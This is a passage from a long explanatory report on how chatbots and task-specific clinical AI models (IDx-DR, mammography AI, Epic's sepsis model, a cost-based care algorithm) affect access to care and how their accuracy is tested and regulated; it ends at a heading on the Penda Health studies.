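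The polls support this explanation only in part. Speed was by far the most common reason in KFF's poll, but wanting a quick answer doesn't always mean a doctor is hard to reach. A mother who wants an answer at once because her clinic takes four days to reply has an access problem, but a man who wonders whether coffee affects his blood pressure would probably ask a chatbot even if he could easily see his doctor. Many people interviewed for *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* were somewhere in between, with symptoms that worried them but did not clearly justify the wait, the journey or time off work.

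Shpiner wants medical practices to offer their own chatbots. Patients could use them overnight, and staff would read the conversations within a day or so and call anyone who had described something serious. Emergency departments already have nurses check the previous day's discharges in this way. The plan would catch some of the patients whom a chatbot wrongly reassures, although a day is too long to wait with a stroke. It also needs staff time, which practices with poor access lack.

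### Do users then see a clinician more or less often?

Surveys on this question disagree:

- In Gallup's survey, 14% of recent users had skipped a visit in the past 30 days because of AI advice.
- In the British poll, about a fifth of those using chatbots for health advice decided against a consultation because of something a chatbot had told them.
- EMARKETER's *Consumers are letting chatbot advice decide whether they seek care* (2026) reports on a survey by the company eHealth, in which the advice led 37% of users not to get care and 30% to get it.
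- In a Saudi survey, *Assessing the Use, Impact, and Perspectives of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, 22.3% had postponed a doctor's visit because AI reassured them, and 25.3% had sought care because AI recommended it.
- In a Rock Health survey, 40% consulted a provider after using a chatbot, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI chatbot use for health information up 16% from 2024*. Many of them may have planned to do so anyway.

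The eHealth figures suggest slightly less care overall, and the Saudi figures slightly more. All of these surveys rely on people's own accounts of why they acted, and their questions differed. None measured whether the skipped visits were necessary, so they count skipping an appointment for a cold, which saves everyone time, the same as skipping one for a blood clot, which can be fatal.

Gallup's headline projection that about 14 million adults had skipped a visit also looks wrong. For that to be 14% of recent users, there would have to be 100 million of them. But West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026), the press release for the same survey, puts the number who have *ever* used AI for health at just over 66 million. Fourteen per cent of that is about 9 million, and the true figure should be lower still because not all 66 million were recent users.

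Young adults are the least likely to follow up with a doctor. In KFF's poll, 21% of all adults under 30 had used AI for physical health advice and then not seen a doctor, about twice the share among older adults. Many young people are healthy and may not have needed to go. But young adults also most often had no provider or appointment, so some probably wanted care and could not get it.

### Who is least able to spot a mistake

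People with poor access to doctors may also have the most trouble recognising bad advice. They have nobody to correct it, and some have little experience with medical language. In the warning experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people who knew less about AI trusted it more. In another poll, KFF found that most people who get health information from AI or social media are confident they can tell true information from false, but few check what they read with a doctor or another source.

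The way people write can also change the advice they get. Gourabathina and colleagues altered patients' messages without changing the medical facts, for example by adding typing errors, extra spaces or uncertain language. The LLMs they tested, which are now old, recommended managing the problem at home about 7% to 9% more often after these changes. People who find writing difficult, or who write in a second language, may therefore get less urgent advice for the same symptoms.

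Language is another source of error. *Better to Ask in English* (Jin, Chandra and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 on health questions in English, Spanish, Chinese and Hindi, and found that its English answers were more often correct and more consistent. One likely reason is that the training text contains much more English, and so fewer medical facts in other languages. Newer models have probably narrowed the gap for widely written languages, but it may still be large for languages with little text online, many of which are spoken in the countries with the fewest doctors. A chatbot can also give advice that doesn't suit the user's location, such as recommending a drug that no local pharmacy sells.

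Research has done little to fill these gaps. AMIE's clinic study excluded people whose main language was not English, and SymptomAI's main study recruited Fitbit users in the United States. The study at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, tested an LLM that assisted clinicians rather than one that patients used alone.

People who struggle to judge a chatbot's answer may struggle just as much with search results, and a chatbot can at least simplify or translate its answer when asked. A fair test would compare chatbots with search engines among people with low health literacy, in their own languages. Until someone runs that test, the worry that these users may misjudge a chatbot's answers is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that they would be better off without a chatbot.

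### Extra demand and an excuse not to provide care

Over-triage is a bigger problem where clinicians are scarce. Hua and colleagues warn that advising people to seek urgent care unnecessarily can add to demand. In Mount Sinai's home-care cases, ChatGPT Health often advised appointments patients did not need. Suppose a rural nurse can see 30 patients a day, and chatbots send her six more who could have stayed at home. If she sees them, six others must wait, and one of those may be seriously ill.

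Bad advice can also use up time during a visit. One doctor told Scientific American that he may spend the first 10 minutes of a 15-minute appointment talking a patient out of what the chatbot recommended. Shpiner sees these conversations more positively, because a patient's questions to the chatbot can reveal a fear the doctor needs to know about. Chatbots may also prevent some visits. In Gallup's survey, 19% of recent users said AI had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures, but most patients can't judge whether a test was unnecessary. Nobody seems to have measured whether chatbots add more work than they save.

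Another objection is that a government may feel less pressure to open a clinic in a poor district if people there can ask a chatbot. That would leave the people who most need an examination or treatment with only a chatbot. This fear is plausible, though there is no clear evidence that any government has cut services for this reason, and taking the chatbot away would not provide a clinic. A government can avoid the problem by measuring access by the number of clinicians, waiting times and completed treatments, without counting chatbot use.

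OpenAI accepts that AI will not reopen a closed hospital. But its document describing hospital deserts also urges the US Food and Drug Administration to create a clearer route to approval for consumer AI medical devices. The company therefore benefits if regulators accept the argument that chatbots help people who can't easily reach a doctor.

### A worked example with 1,000 emergencies

Some invented numbers make the disagreement more precise. Suppose 1,000 people with real emergencies ask a chatbot about them. The chatbot persuades 60% of those who would otherwise have stayed at home that they should get care. It also wrongly reassures 10% of those who would have sought care, and they stay at home.

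If 600 of the 1,000 would have gone without the chatbot, it persuades 240 of the other 400 to go and keeps 60 of the 600 at home, so 180 more people get care. If 950 would have gone without it, the chatbot persuades only 30 of the other 50 and keeps 95 of the 950 at home, so 65 fewer people get care.

| Would have gone anyway | Persuaded to go | Wrongly kept at home | Change in people getting care |
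|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 240 | 60 | +180 |
| 857 | 86 | 86 | 0 |
| 950 | 30 | 95 | −65 |

If *p* is the share who would have gone anyway, the gain is 0.6 × (1 − *p*) and the loss is 0.1 × *p*. They are equal when 0.6 = 0.7 × *p*, so *p* = 0.6/0.7, or about 86%. The chatbot increases the number of people who get care when *p* is below that level and reduces it when *p* is above.

The same chatbot could therefore help in a place where many people stay at home with emergencies and do harm where nearly everyone goes for care. This supports the access argument only if people with poor access are as easy to persuade as everyone else. A person who stays at home because of cost or lack of transport may believe the warning and still not go. If 600 of 1,000 people would have gone anyway, and the chatbot persuades only 10% of the rest, 40 more people get care but 60 are kept away, a net loss of 20.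 The break-even share of people who would have gone anyway falls to 50%.

Nobody has measured any of the three quantities for people with real emergencies:

- **The share who would have gone without a chatbot.** Pollsters ask people why they used one, but do not know which of them had an emergency.
- **The share of those staying at home whom it persuades to go.** The Saudi survey counted people who sought care on AI's recommendation, but for any problem, however minor.
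- **The share of those about to go whom it wrongly reassures.** Mount Sinai measured what ChatGPT Health advised in written cases, not whether a sick person would have followed the advice.

Interviewing patients in emergency departments would not be enough, because most of the people who were wrongly reassured would be at home. The example also treats every emergency as equally serious and assumes that everyone who goes arrives in time. *Patient use of AI chatbots* (Hutnyan, 2026) concludes that we know "next to nothing" about patients who use these tools on their own. That is a little too strong given the polls and trials, but it is accurate about how the tools affect who gets care.

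### Using a chatbot when care is far away or expensive

People who can't easily see a doctor can ask a chatbot what a visit would give them that they can't get at home, and where they could get it for less:

> I'm 39, have no insurance and live an hour from the nearest clinic. Since yesterday it has burned when I urinate and I've needed to go all the time. I have no fever, back pain or vomiting, and I'm not pregnant. Ask me anything else you need to know. Do I need a test or a prescription, how soon, and what are the cheapest safe ways to get one?

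A good reply would explain that this sounds like a bladder infection, which often needs an antibiotic, and that fever, back pain or vomiting would need same-day care. It would also suggest a video appointment, a free or low-cost clinic, or a pharmacist, who in some places can treat simple infections. The user should confirm prices and opening hours directly, because a chatbot may invent them or give outdated ones.

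Someone who speaks two languages can describe the symptoms in the one they know best, then start a new chat and ask again in the other. If the answers differ on how urgent the problem is, the more urgent one is the safer choice.

Cost should not keep anyone at home with the warning signs of an emergency. US law requires nearly all hospital emergency departments to examine anyone who comes in and stabilise any emergency, whether or not the person can pay. Hospitals can still send a bill, but many have financial assistance programmes that reduce it.

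## How task-specific clinical models are tested, and how they have performed

A task-specific clinical model performs one fixed task, so researchers can test it more directly than a chatbot. The usual steps are to define the intended use, label the data, train the model, set a threshold, validate it externally, run a prospective trial, obtain clearance and monitor the model after release. Developers don't always complete every step, and some models used in hundreds of hospitals later turned out to work badly.

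### From intended use to a trained model

A model's intended use specifies who the model is for, who operates it and what its output means. IDx-DR, a test for diabetic retinopathy that its maker now sells as LumineticsCore, has a narrow intended use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised health care providers to use it only to detect more-than-mild retinopathy in adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy.

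Problems arise when people expect a model to detect conditions it was not designed to find. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that 11 participants had an enlarged optic cup, a hollow in the optic nerve that can be a sign of glaucoma. IDx-DR did not flag six of them. The software had not failed, since it was not designed to find glaucoma, but a patient who hears that an eye test was clear might skip a full examination.

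The next step is to label each training example with the right answer. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the labelling for a breast-screening model from the German company Vara. The labels came from radiologists' reports, radiologists' marks on the images, and biopsies. The developers also used women's later screenings to confirm that mammograms labelled "normal" were normal.

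Bad labels are hard to notice because developers usually test a model against the same kind of label they trained it on, so a model that has learned the mistakes still scores well. The problem shows only when someone applies a different standard. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a Dutch study in which IDx-DR's sensitivity was 91% under one system for grading retinopathy and 68% under another.

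Developers hold back some examples from training to test the model. If pictures of the same patient end up in both the training and test sets, the test is too easy. A model can also learn a shortcut. If a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, the model may learn to recognise that machine's pictures instead of the disease. It will then look accurate until another hospital tries it.

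### Thresholds, outside tests and trials

Vara's developers set two thresholds so that the software would tag about 60% of mammograms as normal and raise an alarm on about 1.5%. A threshold can stop working well when the patients or the equipment change. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports on Google's mammography AI, which researchers first tested on 115,973 stored mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. They then ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect anyone's care. The data from those sites differed enough from the stored mammograms that the threshold needed resetting. A clinic can spot this problem by tracking the share of patients the model flags.

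Researchers often summarise an external validation with the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin and 1 is perfect. A model's AUC at one hospital may be a poor guide to its AUC at another. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external validations of a single sepsis model with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

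In a prospective trial, researchers fix the software and its performance targets before enrolling new patients. This can reveal problems that tests on stored data miss, such as blurred photographs, alarms that staff ignore, or patients who never attend their referral. An accurate model still may not improve anyone's health. To find out whether it does, researchers have to compare patients whose care includes the model with similar patients whose care does not, preferably by assigning them at random.

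### Clearance, and the FDA's list of AI devices

The FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). About three-quarters of the devices authorised by the end of 2025 were for radiology. None of the listed devices uses generative AI, and general chatbots fall outside the device rules largely because their makers don't declare a medical purpose.

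Most of these devices entered the market through a route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* found that 1,195 of 1,247 devices (96%) in an earlier version of the list had used this route. The maker still has to submit performance tests, but it does not usually have to show that patients do better. The older device may have used the same route, so a series of products can reach the market without any trial of patient outcomes.

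Randomised evidence is rare. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) reports that, among 691 cleared devices, clearance documents cited a randomised trial for 1.6% and reported patient outcomes for fewer than 1%, and that 5.8% of the devices were later recalled. The true share with a randomised trial is probably somewhat higher, because researchers often run trials after a product is on sale, and the clearance documents would not mention those.

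The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that some medical software needs no clearance. US law exempts certain programs that give recommendations to health professionals, provided the professionals can independently review the basis for them. Programs for administrative work are also exempt. The FDA had authorised neither the first version of Epic's sepsis model nor the care-management algorithm discussed below.

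After release, makers have to report injuries and malfunctions, but a model can get worse without causing an incident that anyone recognises. Makers normally need to file a new submission for a significant change, unless the FDA has already approved a plan that says what will change and how they will test it. Congress recently ordered the FDA to report on whether it needs more power to monitor AI devices in use.

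An update can also improve the main result without helping the hardest cases. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of one mammography AI. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found by screening, up from 87.1% with the older version. It gave that score to 44.5% of the cancers found between screenings, compared with 45.0% for the older version.

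### IDx-DR, the eye test that needs no specialist

Diabetic retinopathy suits this kind of software because early treatment can save sight, but fewer than half of American patients with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should. In 2018 IDx-DR became the first AI system the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician also reading the image.

Abràmoff, who led the pivotal trial, founded the company that makes the test. The team enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care offices. Existing staff, most with no experience of eye photography, took the pictures after four hours of training. The developers had locked the software before the trial began. For comparison, expert photographers took more detailed images covering more than twice as much of the retina, and an independent reading centre in Wisconsin graded them.

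These are the results for the 819 people whom the team could fully analyse:

| | More than mild disease | No or mild disease |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR flagged | 173 | 65 |
| IDx-DR did not flag | 25 | 556 |

After statistical adjustment, IDx-DR's sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%, above the goals of 85% and 82.5% that the team had discussed with the FDA. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity was 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure may be below the goal. Most of the cases it missed were less advanced, and it identified all 16 people with the most severe form of retinopathy.

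An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% in the laboratory. Abràmoff and colleagues had expected a lower figure in the trial, because ordinary clinic staff took the photographs and the standard for the right answer was stricter. Patients can expect a similar drop when any medical AI moves from the laboratory to a clinic.

Later results depend heavily on whether staff can get a usable photograph. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the system on 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital, of whom only 63.4% received a result. For the others, staff could not take the photographs or the software could not analyse them. Older people and those with cataracts or small pupils were the most likely to get no result.

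When IDx-DR gave a grade, the grade matched the eye specialist's in 54.2% of cases, was too severe in 41.0% and was too mild in 4.8%. Among the patients it graded, IDx-DR detected 94.4% of severe cases.

The German test was harder than the American one. Hunfeld and colleagues did not allow pupil-widening drops, which 23.6% of participants in the pivotal trial had needed, or let staff retake pictures that the software had rejected. Many of their patients were already known to have retinopathy and some were children, two groups for whom the FDA had not authorised the test. *Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice* better reflects routine use. Of 1,350 patients, 209 (15%) had unusable images. Two retina specialists agreed with all 795 of the software's negative results, but they judged the same photographs, so they could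 not have seen disease outside the frame.

*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of whether IDx-DR gets more people examined. The trial assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 to either an immediate IDx-DR test at their diabetes clinic or a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the first group completed an examination, compared with 22% in the second. The test's main advantage is that patients do not have to make another trip, which largely explains the difference.

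Of the 25 young people with an abnormal result, 16 (64%) then saw a specialist. Wolf and colleagues compare this with the 22% in the referral group, but the two figures measure different things because nobody had told that group they might have eye disease. The trial did not measure whether anyone had better eyesight as a result, and it used the software on people younger than the FDA's authorisation covers.

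Few patients have benefited so far. *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* cites an analysis in which fewer than 5% of patients with diabetes had AI eye screening between 2019 and 2023.

### AI-supported mammography in Sweden and Germany

In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could reduce this work without missing cancers. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and highlighted suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10.

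Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, report these results:

| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The AI group had 29% more cancers detected with 44% fewer readings, and no significant increase in false positives. But finding more cancers doesn't always help patients, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused problems, and treating those is a harm of screening. Of the 76 extra cancers, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, and some of these might never have spread.

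The main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. If AI finds dangerous cancers earlier, fewer should appear between screenings. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

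Before the trial, the team decided that AI-supported reading would pass if they could rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%. It passed narrowly, since the data are compatible with anything from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. The trial therefore shows that AI-supported reading is not much worse on this measure, but it doesn't prove that AI support prevents interval cancers. Sensitivity rose significantly, from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. These are strong results given how much less reading the radiologists did.

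The results apply to radiologists working with AI, and Gommers told AJMC's *Change is Coming* that the results do not support replacing radiologists. The trial tested one product in one part of Sweden and has not shown whether using AI reduces deaths from breast cancer.

The German PRAIM study followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. Vara's software tagged the least suspicious mammograms as normal. It also had a "safety net", an alert that appeared when a radiologist judged a mammogram to be clear but the software had rated it highly suspicious. The radiologist then decided whether to look again.

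After adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and slightly fewer women in the AI group had to return for tests. The safety net led radiologists to diagnose 204 cancers they would otherwise have missed. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in images the AI had tagged as normal, so screening would have missed these cancers if nobody had read those images.

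PRAIM is weaker evidence than MASAI because radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some used Vara's software for mammograms tagged as normal and their old software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues discovered this during the study and adjusted their analysis. The unadjusted rates were closer together, at 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000. The correction seems reasonable, and several checks supported it, but random assignment would have avoided the problem.

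PRAIM found one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and about 60% of these extra cancers were in situ. It had no results on interval cancers when it was published, so it can't show how many of the extra diagnoses helped the women who received them. Some of its authors work for Vara.

### Early computer-aided mammography

An older generation of mammography software had also looked promising. The FDA approved the first computer-aided detection program in 1998. After a radiologist had looked at a mammogram, the program marked suspicious spots on it, and early studies suggested that it could pick up cancers radiologists had overlooked. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began paying extra for the use of such software, and by 2008 about three-quarters of Medicare's screening mammograms involved it.

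*Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) covered 429,345 mammograms from 43 American facilities, seven of which had introduced computer-aided detection software. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% after the software was introduced, and biopsies rose by about 20%. The cancer detection rate hardly changed, going from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms.

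If a clinic screens 20,000 women, a three-point fall in specificity means about 600 more false alarms, while the rise in detection, if it was real, means one more cancer found. Earlier tests had measured whether the software could mark a cancer, but not how radiologists would respond to its many false marks.

Lehman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, addressed much of the possible objection that the software was new to the radiologists in the earlier research and that digital mammograms were replacing film. They compared digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, 495,818 read with the software and 129,807 read without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms in both groups. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, and specificity was almost the same.

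Radiologists who read mammograms both with and without the software had lower sensitivity when they used it. Some may have relied on it and dismissed areas it had not marked. Neither study randomly assigned mammograms, so differences between women or clinics could have affected the results. However, a large benefit would probably have shown up in samples of this size.

Newer systems learn from far more images, and radiologists use them differently. In MASAI, software was used to select which mammograms needed a second reader, while Vara's alarm appeared only when a radiologist had called a mammogram clear that the software rated highly suspicious. Researchers also tested these products in very large screening studies before most programmes had adopted them, whereas computer-aided detection had been in wide use for years before the studies by Fenton and Lehman appeared.

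### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages organs, and quick treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, whose software holds the medical records of many American hospitals, offered a model that calculated each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

In 2021 Wong, Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covered 38,455 stays at their own hospital. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The Michigan team found 0.63. This table works out the alerts from their figures:

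| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. Over the study's ten and a half months, the model newly flagged about 22 patients a day, fewer than three of whom had sepsis.

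Doctors already suspected sepsis in many of those cases. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 who had not received antibiotics in time. These patients were the most likely to benefit from a warning, but the model flagged about 38 patients for each one of them. Staff who answer dozens of alerts to find one such patient may start to ignore them.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, attributed the gap between claimed and measured accuracy mainly to how Epic had labelled sepsis cases. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and counted it as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise and when. It also used antibiotic orders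 as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already acted.

Singh said that the two sides disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it begins, and that Epic's definition was not the one that matters to patients. He did not accuse Epic of miscalculating. The model did better in some other hospitals, but this variation is a reason for each hospital to test it before using it.

Epic released a second version in 2022 that uses a clinical definition of sepsis and can be adjusted to each hospital's patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with Epic's figures of 0.83 to 0.86, and the new version performed better than the old one at every site.

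False alarms are still a burden. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The score needed to catch that 60% ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or too few. The researchers also had to leave out up to 30% of sepsis cases at one site, because the model can't give a reliable score for patients who become septic within the first hour and before a blood count is available.

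The study did not measure whether the new version saves lives. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original.

### The algorithm that mistook cost for need

Many American health systems run programmes that give extra help, such as a dedicated nurse, to patients with complicated illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that helped to choose these patients. The study used records for 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large teaching hospital, including the algorithm's scores and the patients' illnesses.

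The algorithm did not use race as an input. It predicted the cost of each patient's care over the following year, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. Its cost predictions were fairly accurate for both groups, but at the same level of illness, Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year, partly because they had worse access to care. The algorithm therefore rated them as healthier than they were.

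At the score where patients automatically qualified for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Black patients made up 17.7% of those above that score, but would have made up 46.5% if the hospital had chosen people by illness.

Obermeyer and colleagues found this only because they compared the algorithm's scores with a separate measure of health. A test of the algorithm's accuracy would not have revealed it, because the algorithm predicted costs well. The mistake was choosing costs as the thing to predict.

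The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost. In a national set of about 3.7 million patients, this reduced the bias, measured as the excess of chronic illnesses among Black patients with the same score, by 84%. A better label can therefore remove most of such a bias, though the result doesn't show how many health systems switched to the new version, or whether other companies' algorithms, many of which also predict cost, have changed.

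### Do doctors lose skill when they rely on AI?

A model that passes all its tests can still change the people who use it. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can draw a box around a possible growth on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists colonoscopy and breast screening as the areas with the strongest evidence of benefit, because both have randomised trials.

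*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared how often doctors found adenomas without AI before and after their centres introduced it. The four Polish centres began using AI in late 2021 for some colonoscopies but not others. The study covered 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

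A fall of six percentage points would be serious, because patients whose doctors find fewer adenomas are more likely to develop bowel cancer later. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the boxes may search less carefully without them. In a commentary published with the study, Omer Ahmad of University College London said the finding was a reason to be careful about adopting AI quickly and to protect basic skills.

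Other researchers doubted that AI was the cause. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced. Busier or more tired doctors might have found less even without AI. He also thought it unlikely that doctors with decades of experience would lose their skill within three months.

Another reason for doubt is that after the introduction, doctors who had the AI switched on found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also lower than the 28.4% before. AI usually raises detection, so something else may have changed as well, such as the mix of patients. The study was not randomised and could not rule this out. However, doctors did worse with the AI off than with it on during the same period. This is consistent with their having come to depend on it, but an ordinary benefit from the AI would produce the same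 difference.

The study's warning therefore needs a better test. Researchers could randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then have all of them work without it and compare the results. Until then, hospitals can schedule some examinations without AI and track each doctor's detection rate in them, which would also show how well they would cope if the software failed.

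## How general chatbots differ from those models in evidence and regulation

Epic's first sepsis model performed one task and gave one score, which let researchers find its faults by comparing that score with what later happened to each patient. A general chatbot is much harder to check this way, and in most cases no regulator requires anyone to check it before the public uses it. However, some LLM systems have now gone through randomised trials, while many task-specific models reached hospitals without one.

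### The two compared point by point

IDx-DR, the test for diabetic eye disease, is a good example of a task-specific model because its evidence is unusually complete.

| | IDx-DR | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Photographs of the retina, from adults with diabetes | Any text, and often photographs, files or medical records, from anyone |
| Output | Refer to a specialist, screen again later, or no usable image | Free text of any length, which can mix facts, advice and questions |
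| Error rate for a defined population | Sensitivity 87.2% and specificity 90.7% in primary care patients with diabetes | Known only for particular sets of cases or questions |
| Version | Locked before the trial, and a significant change normally needs a new filing | The company can change the model, its instructions or its safety features at any time |
| Who reads the output | Clinic staff, who can arrange a referral | Usually only the person who asked |
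| Who monitors harm | The maker must report injuries and malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | The company, as it chooses, along with reporters and courts |

Even a good trial may take a year to plan, run and publish, and by then the company has often replaced the model it tested, as happened with the Oxford trial.

The IDx-DR column describes medical AI at its best. Outside researchers found the problems with Epic's sepsis model and with the algorithm that used cost as a proxy for need, as they have with chatbots.

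### Why "health questions" have no sensitivity

To measure sensitivity, researchers need a defined condition, a defined group of people, an output that counts as yes or no, and a way to establish the right answer without the test. The eye test meets all four requirements, but "health questions" meet none of them, because the person asking may want a diagnosis, an explanation or reassurance, and a reply may be partly right.

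Researchers could still grade each answer as acceptable or not and report the average. But the average would depend on who was asking, as in this invented example of one chatbot with two groups of users:

| Type of question | Acceptable answers | Share of questions, group A | Share of questions, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a medical term means | 98% | 80% | 20% |
| A common symptom | 90% | 19% | 60% |
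| An emergency | 60% | 1% | 20% |
| **All questions** | | **96.1% acceptable** | **85.6% acceptable** |

The chatbot is equally good in both groups, but its overall scores differ by more than ten percentage points. Readers cannot tell from either average that it fails in four out of ten emergencies.

Researchers could measure something narrower, such as how often a particular chatbot advises calling an ambulance when an adult who is having a heart attack describes their symptoms to it. But it would be hard to find enough of these people. The pivotal trial of IDx-DR included 198 people with the disease it detects, and its estimate of sensitivity still had a confidence interval about nine percentage points wide. If one in 50 people who ask a chatbot about a symptom has an emergency of any kind, researchers would need about 10,000 people to find 200 emergencies, and many more to find 200 heart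 attacks. They would also have to learn what was really wrong with each person, which would mean matching the chatbot company's conversations to diagnoses that usually only hospitals have.

The FDA has run into the same difficulty. MedTech Dive reports that the agency thinks some generative AI devices have too many possible inputs and outputs to test. It is therefore considering a "competency-based assessment", modelled on how doctors qualify through exams and supervised work. A medical exam also covers only a small part of what a doctor will face, but doctors who pass then spend years under supervision.

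### LLMs against conventional models on patient records

Researchers can directly compare chatbots with conventional models when the task has a fixed answer, such as predicting from a hospital record whether a patient will die or be readmitted within a month. The conventional models have mostly done better.

Brown, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks than locally trained machine learning models*, used records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center and from MIMIC-IV, a public research database. They compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with gradient-boosted trees, a common type of conventional model that combines many small decision trees. These are the AUCs:

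| | Vanderbilt | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional model | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

The conventional model was also better calibrated. *ClinicalBench* (2024) compared 22 LLMs with 11 conventional models on predicting death, readmission and length of stay, and reached a similar conclusion.

This is probably because a conventional model learns from thousands of past patients how much each measurement matters at that hospital. An LLM that has only learned about kidney failure from text can recognize high creatinine as a bad sign, but can't tell how much it raises the risk for a particular group of patients. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so newer LLMs would probably narrow the gap, especially if they can run a statistical model instead of estimating the risk themselves.

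Language models do better when the useful information is in written notes. In 2023, researchers at New York University reported in *Nature* that NYUTron, a language model they trained on their hospitals' notes, beat conventional models on five prediction tasks, raising the AUC by roughly 5% to 15%. NYUTron was small by today's standards and had learned from local patients' notes, so its success is not evidence that an ordinary chatbot would do the same.

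The supplement to *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (2026) mentions other tasks that suit LLMs, such as extracting details about cancer from radiology reports. It also cites research in which LLMs failed to choose the right medical calculator. Someone who wants to know their ten-year risk of a heart attack is better off asking a chatbot which established calculator doctors use, then entering the numbers themselves.

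### The Penda Health studies

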